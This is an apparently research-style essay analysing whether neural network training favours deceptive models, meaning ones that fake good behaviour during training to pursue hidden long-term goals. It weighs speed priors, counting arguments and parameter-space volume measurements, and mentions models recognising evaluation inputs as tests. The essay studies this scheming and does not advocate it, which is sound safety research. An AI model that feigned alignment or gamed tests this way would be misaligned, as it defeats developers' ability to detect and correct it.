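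The reply only partly answers the objection. The optimiser drops out of the comparison because all three programs contain the same one. But if real networks mix their goals with skills and rules of thumb that suit those goals, a model that wants paperclips and a model that wants to write good code would have different optimisers. Carlsmith gives the example of two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other because he will eventually be paid and can spend the money on paperclips. The first may well be better at it, because he has more feeling for bricks. Carlsmith puts little weight on this argument, but it suggests that mixing would favour the honest model, which is also the view taken in the post. Mixing would also make the size of that advantage impossible to calculate.

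Another commenter argued that working out the training objective takes hardly any extra time, because a good optimiser has to understand its environment anyway. The author answered that an honest model could then also work out the objective instead of storing it. Its pointer goal would be "find out what is wanted and do it", while the deceptive model would have the longer chain "I want paperclips, so I should find out what is wanted and do it". Both models have to work out what is wanted, and the deceptive model's only extra computation is the step from wanting paperclips to complying. The speed argument still favours the pointer goal, but by much less than the comparison with the slow deceptive program suggests.

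A further objection applies to models that search for a method before using it. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reports the claim that a sharp speed prior could "squeeze out" the thinking that deception requires, and the rebuttal that training may instead produce such a search. In Hubinger's version of the rebuttal, the fastest search takes the first method that works, which will tend to have a short description. Training that favours speed could thus produce a model whose own search favours simplicity, and the simplicity argument for deception would then apply to the methods that search finds. *Musings on the Speed Prior* also offers the reply that a simplicity prior has a similar weakness, since the simplest search need not itself favour simplicity.

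### Linear and logarithmic prices

The combined prior above charges for time linearly, so every extra step costs $g$ bits. The best-known speed priors in theoretical computer science charge for the logarithm of time instead. Leonid Levin defined a measure, usually written $Kt$, that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\, |p| + \log_2 t(p) : p \text{ outputs } x \,\}$$

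*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) explains the logarithm through universal search, a procedure that runs all programs side by side and gives a program of length $|p|$ a fraction $2^{-|p|}$ of the available time. A 20-bit program gets about a millionth of the time. A program that needs $t$ steps finishes after about $t \times 2^{|p|}$ steps of the whole search. The logarithm of that number is $|p| + \log_2 t$, so making a program one bit longer delays the search as much as doubling its running time.

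Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant that follows Levin's measure more directly and gives each program a weight of

$$\frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p)}$$

They also showed that Schmidhuber's original weights are proportional to roughly $2^{-2|p|}/t(p)$, so each bit of program length counts twice as much as in the variant. In the variant, a program that takes 10 per cent longer to run than another incurs a penalty of $\log_2 1.1$, or about 0.14 bits.

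Levin's penalty on run time is small enough to reverse the conclusion reached with a linear one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest model takes 10,000 steps, a deceptive one takes 11,000, and the deceptive model's goal is 7 bits shorter. With a linear penalty of 0.01 bits per step, the extra 1,000 steps add 10 bits, and the honest model is eight times as probable. With Levin's penalty they add only 0.14 bits, and the deceptive model is about 116 times as probable. The deceptive model would have to take 128 times as long as the honest one before the two became equally probable. Under Schmidhuber's original prior, it would have to take more than 16,000 times as long.

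A small enough linear penalty on running time gives the same winner as Levin's logarithmic one, but the two change differently as tasks get longer. If deception always adds 10 per cent to the running time, its linear penalty grows with the length of the task while its logarithmic penalty stays at 0.14 bits. If it always adds 1,000 steps, the linear penalty stays the same and the logarithmic penalty shrinks towards zero. Filan and colleagues proved that the slower programs in a speed prior eventually stop mattering, but only when their running time grows faster than that of a rival. A deceptive model that is slower by a constant factor would not meet that condition.

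No one has derived either penalty from how SGD works. The logarithm comes from universal search, which divides its time among all possible programs, while SGD adjusts a single network. The linear penalty was chosen for convenience, and the 2022 post concedes in a footnote that the true trade-off probably would not let one add penalties up like this. The post's explanation of why time matters fits a logarithmic penalty better. It says that developers have a fixed budget, so running a network more often in each episode leaves fewer episodes to learn from. Going from one run per episode to two halves the number of episodes, but going from ten to eleven removes only one episode in eleven. The loss depends on the ratio of the running times, as the penalty does in Levin's measure.

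### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith compares the extra computation deception needs with the parameters a simpler goal saves, each as a share of the network's total. He supposes a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 serial steps on each input. If deciding to behave well takes ten of those steps, and the model cannot begin the task until it has decided, deception uses about 0.1% of the computation. His most generous estimate is that a simpler goal saves a millionth of the parameters, or 0.0001%. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably uses a larger share than the simpler goal saves, even before counting the computation needed to check for opportunities.

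The calculation assumes that a given percentage of computation matters about as much as the same percentage of parameters. This is only one way to weigh them, and Levin's measure gives computation much less weight. In that measure, ten extra steps in 10,000 add about 0.0014 bits, so a deceptive goal that was one bit shorter would have a large advantage. Carlsmith calls his calculation hazy and lists cases it may not fit, such as models that can do the extra reasoning in parallel with the task or remember its result. He also thinks both differences could easily be too small to matter compared with factors such as how early training stops or how much room a model has for written reasoning.

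### Is speed a prior at all?

An exchange rate assumes that training penalises slow computation even when the slowness does no harm. The commenter on the behavioural selection model doubted this assumption. The model, which Alex Mallen developed with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, helps to settle when that doubt is justified.

The model treats an AI system as a set of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. A pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. To predict which patterns will end up in control, one draws a graph of causes and effects. In the graph for a coding agent, actions affect how many tests the code passes and how highly a second network rates it. These determine the reward, which determines how much influence the pattern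 has once the agent is in use. A pattern's fitness is how much it increases its own influence through these effects. The implicit prior covers anything else that makes training favour one pattern over another.

In the basic version of the graph, a fitness-seeker, a deceptive model and a well-chosen kludge can all have the highest possible fitness, so only the prior can separate them. A prior that favours speed favours fitness-seekers over deceptive models, because fitness-seekers skip the reasoning about long-term goals. It may favour kludges over both, because a habit tied to one kind of situation needs little planning. But a deceptive model could rely on the same habits for routine work and plan only when something unusual happens.

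Written reasoning fits the commenter's view. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* says AI companies probably subtract reward for long outputs to save money. Such a penalty belongs in the graph because it works entirely through reward. Limits on serial steps can also work through reward. A model that uses ten layers for deceptive reasoning has ten fewer for the task, and scores worse if the task needs them. If the task leaves layers to spare, the reasoning doesn't lower the score, so the exchange rate through this route is zero. Speed would belong in the prior only if SGD had its own bias towards shorter chains of reasoning, and Mallen's reply to the commenter gives no evidence of one.

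*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) guesses that the effect of extra computation on reward hardly matters for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason at length by reinforcement learning. Suppose someone started similar training with a model whose written reasoning always opened with a short deceptive passage. The paper gives a 75% chance that the passage would survive, even with a mild penalty on length, because training would leave plenty of room for unneeded reasoning and the model would rarely produce reasoning without the passage.

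The same author thinks speed could matter indirectly. A model uses the same weights for long reasoning and for short answers, and short answers leave little room for deceptive planning. If training makes the model behave well when it answers briefly, some of that good behaviour may carry over to its long reasoning.

There is some evidence that training can leave long and apparently wasteful reasoning in place. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model trained by reinforcement learning that, in nearly any interaction, reasoned at great length about what its environment was really testing, with several layers of "they would want me to think that they want me to think". This is weak evidence that training does little to discourage long computation, because reasoning about what earns reward may have helped the model earn it.

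## The volume argument: how much of parameter space yields a goal

Developers choose a network's architecture and the distribution from which they draw its starting weights, which together determine how probable each behaviour is before training. According to the volume argument, if training roughly preserves these probabilities among the networks that fit the data, it will usually lead to a goal that a large share of weight settings produce. Unlike a simplicity prior, this argument doesn't depend on a choice of programming language, and it doesn't require a rate for trading simplicity against speed, which nobody has measured.

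Measuring how many weight settings yield a goal is different from counting goals or counting functions, the input-output rules a network could compute. People often make the looser claim that there are more deceptive goals than acceptable ones. Much of the debate has been about whether people were counting goals, functions or weight settings.

### Counting goals and counting functions

In his talk, Hubinger said there is essentially one model with the direct goal, since the training objective is one particular thing. There are several models with pointer goals, because different references can lead to the same objective, and a huge number with deceptive goals, because a deceptive model can care about almost anything in the distant future. Counts like this are the basis for what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, that SGD will probably select a deceptive model, other things being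 equal. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up deceptive, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), a post for the AI Optimists blog. Their main objection is that the same reasoning would prove neural networks never generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while a network that memorises its training data can do anything on new inputs. Far more functions memorise than generalise, so by this reasoning SGD should produce a network that memorises.

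They work this out for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all the examples right is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992} \approx 2.75 \times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

The share of these that also get more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet the network did generalise. The count also implies that wider networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, but in practice they generalise as well or better.

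Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for doing badly on held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks classified their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. In one experiment, they all scored below 53% on new data, while a network trained with ordinary SGD reached 98.5%.

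Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. Choosing the chord by picking two random points on the circumference gives 1/3. Picking a random point along a radius and drawing the chord through it at a right angle to the radius gives 1/2, and picking the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere in the disc gives 1/4. The problem is worse for goals, since nobody can say whether wanting paperclips counts as one goal or as many slightly different ones.

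Belrose and Pope also doubt that it makes sense to count goals, because they regard a model's goal as a summary of patterns in its behaviour. They put the chance that deceptive models will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25%.

### Replies to the parody

Hubinger replied in the comments that the parody fails because it ignores how many ways each function can be implemented. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line. Only one straight line passes through them, but a great many programs draw it, because you can pad the shortest one with comments or other bits that do nothing.

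An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. If every program is 2,000 bits long and the line needs 100 of those bits, the other 1,900 can be anything, so $2^{1900}$ programs draw the line. If memorising the points needs 1,000 bits, and another 500 specify what happens everywhere else, there are $2^{500}$ memorising functions. Each leaves 500 bits free and so has $2^{500}$ programs, which makes $2^{1000}$ memorising programs in total. Memorising functions therefore outnumber the line by $2^{500}$ to one, but programs that draw the line outnumber programs that memorise by $2^{900}$ to one.

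Belrose answered that this has little to do with neural networks. Training adjusts the parameters of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than searching over programs or circuits of varying lengths. Belrose therefore thinks that program priors, speed priors and circuit priors do not apply. Hubinger said that one can easily restrict such priors to algorithms of a fixed size, and that he usually does.

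Belrose is right about the priors taken literally, because every model with a given architecture has the same number of weights and takes equally long to run a single pass. But some of a network's weights can be unused, much as a program can contain bits that do nothing, and a function that leaves more weights unused may occupy more of parameter space. Networks could therefore behave as if they had a simplicity prior despite their fixed size, though this would have to be measured.

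Alex Turner, an alignment researcher whose critique grew out of a draft of the post, agreed that counts of functions prove nothing here. He thought a repaired argument would have to estimate what volume of parameter space leads to deceptive models, including every setting of the weights that implements the same function. Hubinger said that his arguments had always been about parameter settings, but agreed that nobody understands parameter space well enough to count over it effectively. Turner found these two statements hard to reconcile. The talk's "one" model with the direct goal cannot be a count of parameter settings, because scaling up the weights into a unit and scaling down the weights out of it usually gives a different setting that computes the same function.

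Carlsmith defended the hazy version with an analogy. Bob went to a restaurant in a city that has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to give "Chinese" a high probability. Suppose we then learn that Bob also played golf last week, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to the wrong guess about his leisure activity, but that hardly affects the guess about the restaurant. It would be different if we learned that Bob had gone out of his way to find Mexican food in another city. Similarly, SGD's tendency to avoid memorising counts against deceptive goals only if its cause also disfavours them. Carlsmith notes that an obvious candidate for that cause is a bias towards simplicity, which might favour deceptive goals.

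The analogy answers the parody of the hazy argument, though the argument remains weak. Restaurants are a fair thing to count because each needs customers to stay open, but there is no comparable reason to expect each long-term goal to get a similar share of trained networks. One commenter proposed sampling something more concrete, the quantities a network computes internally. A capable network computes many predictions about the distant future but needs to compute something that tracks reward almost perfectly only once, so a quantity picked at random would more often concern long-run outcomes. However, SGD does not choose goals by picking internal quantities at random.

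Counting over weights also has a gap, because the share of weight settings that yield a goal predicts the outcome of training only if we know how training samples those settings. In a comment on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a reader imagined listing every setting of the weights in an enormous transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and expected only a vanishing fraction of the superintelligent ones to be friendly. The post's author replied that among all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would produce legs, yet evolution does produce them.

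### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map makes the idea of measuring weight settings exact. In the notation of Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, it takes each setting of the weights $\theta$ to the function $f_\theta$ that the network then computes:

$$\mathcal{M}: \Theta \to \mathcal{F}, \qquad \theta \mapsto f_\theta$$

If we draw the weights from a distribution $P_{\text{par}}$, the volume of a function $f$ is the probability of getting it:

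$$P(f) = \Pr_{\theta \sim P_{\text{par}}}\left(f_\theta = f\right)$$

Every setting of the weights that computes $f$ adds its own probability to this total.

Even a network with two parameters can divide parameter space unevenly among functions. Suppose it answers "yes" when $wx + b$ is positive and "no" otherwise, where the input $x$ is either 0 or 1, and $w$ and $b$ are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. There are four possible functions: always yes, always no, yes only for 0, and yes only for 1. The answer for 0 depends only on $b$. The answer for 1 is different only if $w$ has the opposite sign to $b$ and is larger in absolute value, which happens a quarter of the time. The two constant functions therefore have a volume of 3/8 each and the other two have 1/8 each, whereas weighting all four functions equally would give each 1/4.

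A goal corresponds to more than one function, since two models with the same goal can differ in skill and therefore in behaviour. The volume of the deceptive goals is the total volume of the weight settings that produce any of them. This equals the number of such goals multiplied by their average volume, and the counting argument gives only the number.

### The learning coefficient

The weights of a real network vary continuously, so researchers usually measure a region in which the loss stays close to some minimum. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the volume of that region shrinks as the tolerance $c$ shrinks:

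$$V(c) \propto c^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. The rule holds for small $c$, with an extra logarithmic factor in some cases. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) extended Watanabe's definition, which concerns the best solutions overall, to the neighbourhood of any local minimum.

The mathematician Daniel Murfet gives a simple case in Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024). Suppose the loss near a minimum is the sum of the squares of ten weights. The settings with a loss below $c$ form a ten-dimensional ball of radius $\sqrt{c}$, whose volume is proportional to $c^5$, so $\lambda$ is 5. If two of the weights have no effect on the loss, only eight squares remain and $\lambda$ is 4. Halving $c$ divides the volume by 32 when $\lambda$ is 5 and by 16 when it is 4. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) therefore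 interprets $\lambda$ as the number of additional bits of information needed to halve an already small error.

Between two solutions with the same loss, Bayesian learning with enough data favours the one with the lower $\lambda$. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls this the theory's version of the idea that learning prefers simple solutions, where "simple" means a small $\lambda$ rather than few parameters. It adds that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. Murfet agrees that nobody has rigorously justified the step from Bayesian learning to SGD, and doubts that anyone will soon.

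Researchers can estimate $\lambda$ for fairly large networks. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) mentions work on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Murfet trusts changes in these estimates during training more than their absolute values, because most networks have no known true value to check them against.

A lower learning coefficient $\lambda$ also does not guarantee a larger volume. Suppose that at loss tolerance $c$, one region has a volume of $1{,}000\,c^5$ and another has a volume of $c^4$. The first region has the higher $\lambda$, but it is larger whenever $c$ is above 0.001 and smaller only below that. The theory describes what happens as $c$ approaches zero, but training stops at some finite loss.

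### Two forms of the volume hypothesis

Volume can predict which goal a network learns only if training samples weights roughly in proportion to volume. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) state this assumption, called the volume hypothesis, in a strong form and in a weaker form that they consider more realistic.

According to the strong form, training samples from the Bayesian posterior. The probability density of ending at weights $w$ is then proportional to

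$$\rho(w)\, e^{-L(w)}$$

where $\rho$ is a prior over weights, which they relate to the starting distribution, and $L$ is the loss. If this were true, one low-loss solution could be more likely than another equally good one only by occupying more of parameter space. Scherlis and Belrose think it is probably false for real networks. One reason is that SGD moves down steep directions much faster than shallow ones, so within a single valley of the loss the weights bunch up in a way that the formula does not predict.

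The weaker form allows for this bunching because it applies only between valleys, or basins, and not within them. Under this form, the probability of ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to the volume of the basin that contains it.

An equation in their appendix separates what volume contributes from what training contributes. For two regions $A$ and $B$ with equally low loss,

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \log \frac{\mu(A)}{\mu(B)} + \log \frac{d(A)}{d(B)}$$

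where $P$ is the probability that training ends in a region, $\mu$ is the region's volume, and $d$ is the average factor by which training has raised the probability of the weights there. The strong form makes the last term zero. A looser version requires only that the volume term be larger than the density term. For example, if $A$ has a million times the volume of $B$, but training ends up in $B$ a hundred times as often for its size, $A$ is still 10,000 times as likely.

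If $A$ is the set of weights that give deceptive goals and $B$ the set that give the direct goal, the volume argument holds only if the density term is small for this pair. Path dependence could make it large. If a half-trained model learns the direct goal first, SGD might rarely reach the deceptive region, however big it is.

### SGD compared with random sampling

The best early evidence for the volume hypothesis comes from Mingard and colleagues, who asked whether SGD finds the same functions as randomly sampling parameters would, and equally often. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, with 10,000 images for training and 100 for testing. They identified each function by the labels it gave the test images, so $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions classified the training data perfectly.

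They trained a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each one when it first got every training image right, and counted how often each function appeared. For comparison, they needed the probability of each function among random weights that fit the training data. Waiting for random weights to classify 10,000 images correctly would take impossibly long, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches a random network with infinitely wide layers, and drew a million samples from it.

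The two methods mostly found the same functions. A few tens of functions, out of $10^{30}$, accounted for 90% of the probability under both SGD and random sampling, and the two probabilities for each of these functions typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.70% of the probability under SGD and 99.96% under random sampling. The average test error was 1.88% with SGD and 1.61% with random sampling, although only about one in $10^{25}$ possible functions makes three or fewer mistakes on the test images. The two probabilities also correlated strongly for other optimisers, for convolutional and recurrent networks, and for pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data.

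These results suggest that most of the inductive bias is already in the parameter-function map, rather than supplied by SGD. The match was not perfect, though, and 2.3% of SGD's probability went to functions that a million random samples never produced. That hardly changes the test error of a digit classifier, but a deceptive goal that appeared in 2% of training runs would be serious. The experiment also could not check SGD's probabilities for very rare functions. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) found that the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.

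### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Random sampling is infeasible for a language model, so Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and measure the volume of the region around it, which they call its local volume. The region contains every setting of the weights reachable from the trained network in a straight line without changing its behaviour by more than a set amount. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two networks assign to each possible output, averaged over a sample of inputs. Their usual limit is 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits).

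To find the size of the region, Scherlis and Belrose pick many random directions and search along each for the distance $r$ at which the behaviour has changed too much. In a space with $n$ weights, the ordinary volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$. This volume can be infinite, because some directions never change the behaviour. For example, several pixels near the edge of an image may always be blank, so the weights attached to them do nothing. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this problem by weighting each point according to the distribution from which developers draw the starting weights, which makes the local volume a probability.

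The average is extremely hard to estimate because a few rare directions dominate it. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes about $10^{14{,}700}$ times as much. A random sample will almost certainly miss the longest directions, and Scherlis and Belrose say the simple estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too low. They improve it by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the oversampling. They find flat directions using statistics that Adam, a popular variant of SGD, already keeps during training. This method is very unlikely to produce a large overestimate, so all their figures are in effect lower bounds, and the larger of two estimates is the more accurate.

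For Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, they estimate that the chance of drawing a network with nearly the same behaviour at random is

$$\frac{1}{10^{\,3.6 \times 10^8}}$$

This is about as likely as guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. Expressed in bits, the probability comes to about 39 bits per weight. Computers commonly store a weight in 32 bits or fewer, which suggests the estimate is still much too low, or that training has moved many weights far outside their starting distribution.

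In the most relevant comparison, Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, on a standard set of small photographs. They "poisoned" one copy by also training it to fail on held-out images. By the end of training, the poisoned copy had a smaller local volume than the normal one. This was true with both the simple and the improved estimate, and also when they compared behaviour only on clean training images, where the two networks performed equally well. The volume hypothesis can thus explain why ordinary training does not produce poisoned networks, even though they fit the data.

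For much of training the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after around 30,000 steps, when their results on held-out images also began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose think the extra incentive at first just slowed learning. Local volume tends to fall as a network learns. In Pythia it dropped rapidly at first and then declined smoothly and roughly exponentially. A comparison between two goals would therefore have to use equally trained models, or it might only show which model had learned less.

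Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found that poisoned networks also had smaller volumes on other image data, apart from a few lightly poisoned ones. But they also found that a network trained on a large dataset generalised better than one trained on only a small part of it, even though its volume, measured using the loss on that small part, was smaller. So a large volume may make a solution easier for SGD to find without making it better.

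All of these experiments measured generalisation, and none compared two goals. Scherlis and Belrose describe their results as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis, but say that confirming or refuting any specific version will take more research. They also measured the volume of individual neighbourhoods, whereas the volume argument concerns the total volume for a kind of goal. As Fan and colleagues point out, a type of solution can be common even if each example is small, provided there are enough examples.

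This makes the number of goals relevant again, but its effect may be small. A quadrillion deceptive goals with equal volumes would together have $10^{15}$ times the volume of one, a difference of 15 orders of magnitude. Single measurements of a network's local volume vary by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. If the volumes of individual goals differ by anything like that much, the number of goals is irrelevant. If models with different goals share nearly all their machinery, their volumes might differ by only a few orders of magnitude, and the number of goals could be decisive, but current estimators are far too imprecise to detect such a small difference.

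### Measure, tolerance and inputs

The main weakness of the volume argument is that volume depends on choices the argument leaves open. One is the measure, the distribution from which we draw the weights. In the two-weight network, making $w$ typically ten times as large as $b$ reduces the volume of each constant function from 3/8 to about 0.27. Another is how the inputs are encoded. With the original distribution, writing the inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 gives all four functions a volume of 1/4, so the constant functions no longer have more volume than the others.

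The natural distribution for measuring volume is the one developers use to set the starting weights, and in the dispute over counting Belrose argued that a correct calculation has to use it. This choice is less straightforward for language models because they may acquire many of their goals late in training, when SGD starts from a pretrained network rather than from random weights. A goal that is rare among random networks could be common near a pretrained network that already has the relevant concepts.

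The measured volume also depends on the tolerance. On Pythia, Scherlis and Belrose found that volume falls roughly as the tolerance raised to the power of half the number of weights, so making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the volume by about 15 million orders of magnitude. If the volumes of two goals shrink by the same factor, their ranking stays the same, but a small difference in their exponents could reverse it. Estimates of $\lambda$ similarly depend on how far from the trained network one searches. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), widening the search cannot raise $\lambda$.

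The choice of inputs causes the most difficulty of the three when estimating the volume of deceptive goals. The Pythia estimate compares behaviour on 20 passages of text. On ordinary inputs like these, a deceptive model and a model with the direct goal are supposed to behave identically, so a region of networks that behave the same way could contain both. To separate them, a researcher would need inputs on which the deceptive model stops behaving well, and a capable model might recognise such inputs as a test.

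The poisoned networks suggest a way around this, because their smaller volume could be detected even on images they classified correctly. Scherlis and Belrose hope that similar estimates will eventually help identify deceptive models. Testing this would first require training two equally capable networks that differ in their goals and in as little else as possible.

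## When description length and volume agree, and when all three rankings differ

Nobody can yet measure a goal's volume directly, but the goal's description length might be a good guide to it. Some defenders of the case for expecting deception go further and treat the counting and simplicity arguments as the same argument. Pakman and colleagues similarly regard volume effects as a consequence of simplicity bias.

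Suppose a program has a 20-bit slot for its goal. Each way of filling the slot gives a different goal, and only one gives "be helpful". There are $2^{20}$ fillings, about a million, so a random one has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of being the helpful one. In terms of simplicity, specifying the helpful filling takes 20 extra bits of description, which expresses the same probability, $2^{-20}$, in different units. If nearly any long-term goal would lead a model to behave well in training, the slot can be filled at random in a deceptive model, while a helpful model needs all 20 bits specified.

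### Padding

The general version of this argument relies on padding a short program with bits that do nothing, as in Hubinger's straight-line example. If every program is $T$ bits long and the shortest one for some behaviour needs only $K$ of those bits, the behaviour's share of all programs is at least

$$\frac{2^{T-K}}{2^T} = 2^{-K}$$

The total length $T$ cancels out, so giving every program the same probability favours simple behaviours. Shortening a behaviour's description by one bit doubles its guaranteed share of the probability.

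The share can be larger than $2^{-K}$, because programs unrelated to the shortest one may produce the same behaviour. For a general-purpose programming language with suitable rules about where programs end, the coding theorem keeps the share within a constant factor of $2^{-K}$. Description length and volume then rank behaviours in the same order, apart from near ties. The number of goals also matters, because their shares add up. A million goals that take 60 bits each have about the same total share as a single goal that takes 40 bits, because $2^{20} \times 2^{-60} = 2^{-40}$.

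Belrose objected to program priors because training adjusts a circuit of fixed size. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved that the padding argument also holds for such circuits. They took a narrow network, called the teacher, and asked how likely a much wider network with random weights is to compute the same function. Each weight is equally likely to take any of a fixed number of values, including zero. The wide network matches the teacher if a few of its hidden units have the teacher's weights and every other hidden unit has an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units then have no effect, so they can take any value.

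Suppose the wide network has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output, and so 101,000 weights. A teacher with five hidden units fixes 500 incoming weights and all 1,000 outgoing ones, leaving the other 99,500 free. If each weight has 16 possible values, or four bits, the teacher's function has a volume of at least $2^{-6{,}000}$. For a teacher with 50 hidden units, the guaranteed volume is only $2^{-24{,}000}$. Buzaglo and colleagues also showed that a random network that fits the training data will usually generalise well if there are enough examples. The number of examples needed grows with the number of bits the teacher fixes, which is 6,000 for the five-unit teacher, and not with the 404,000 bits in all the weights.

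The effect depends on simple functions leaving more weights unused than complicated ones do. If exactly one setting of the weights computed each function, making all settings equally likely would make all functions equally likely too. The proof also uses a different sense of "simple" from before, favouring functions that a narrow network can compute, and some functions with short programs need a wide network. The result therefore supports a link between volume and Carlsmith's parameter simplicity more directly than one between volume and program length.

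### The simplicity-bias bound

The best-known attempt to link volume to program length in networks is by Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*. They applied a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived for a wide range of maps from inputs to outputs. For a network, the inputs to the map are the weights and the output is a function $f$, whose volume satisfies

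$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

Here $\tilde{K}(f)$ is a computable estimate of the function's description length, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the map but not on $f$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, a function that takes 100 bits to describe has a volume of at most $2^{-100}$.

The bound holds only if the map is simple, which is true of a network because a short procedure can read the weights, fill in the network and run it on every input. There must also be many possible functions and far more weight settings than functions, and the map must be nonlinear. Finally, the map must not produce mainly outputs like the digits of π, which look random although a short program generates them. Valle Pérez and colleagues call this last condition perhaps the least understood. They also note that the argument shows that any bias towards some outputs will satisfy the bound, but not that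 a map has such a bias.

To test for a bias, the researchers used a small network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single yes-or-no output. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, and the network can express almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. The most common function appeared roughly twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third, and so on down the list. If this pattern holds for all $2^{128}$ functions, their volumes differ by up to 39 orders of magnitude. Every function with a large volume was also simple, measured by how much a standard compression method shortened the list of its outputs.

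As in the two-weight network, the strength of the bias can depend on the distribution of the weights. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) also reports that volume falls exponentially with complexity. Drawing the weights from a wider distribution weakened this bias in some networks, but hardly changed it in networks of ReLU units, the common type that Valle Pérez and colleagues used.

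### Simple functions with little volume

The bound sets a maximum for the volume of each function but no minimum. A complicated function cannot have a large volume, but a simple one can have a small volume or none. For example, the function "exactly one of these two inputs is 1" has a very short description, but its volume is zero in a network with no hidden layer, because such a network cannot compute it.

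*Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) treats such cases as a weakness of the bound, because many simple patterns are rare in practice. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) offers a partial explanation. The further an output's probability falls below the bound, the simpler the inputs that produce it. Most inputs are complex, so outputs far below the bound cannot together account for much of the probability. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) also reports that many outputs fall far below the bound, but that outputs close to it have most of the probability at each level of complexity.

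A randomly drawn output will therefore usually have a probability close to the bound, but this is little help in the debate about goals. Hubinger chose the deceptive goal for its short description rather than drawing it at random from a network's outputs. The bound does not rule out that this goal is one of the many simple outputs with very little volume.

The bias toward simplicity applies to individual functions, not to levels of complexity. If there are $2^{k}$ functions that take $k$ bits to describe, and each has a volume of about $2^{-k}$, then every level of complexity has about the same total volume. Each simple function is then more probable than each complicated one, but a random draw is about as likely to be a 100-bit function as a 10-bit one. A volume argument for deception therefore has to include complicated deceptive goals as well as the simplest one.

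### Bounds for programs and for networks

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives matching limits on the prediction error of a learner that uses programs and one that uses neural networks. It starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of predicting that considers every program and gives more weight to those that have predicted well so far. No computer can carry this out in full, so Bushnaq limits each program to a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of steps.

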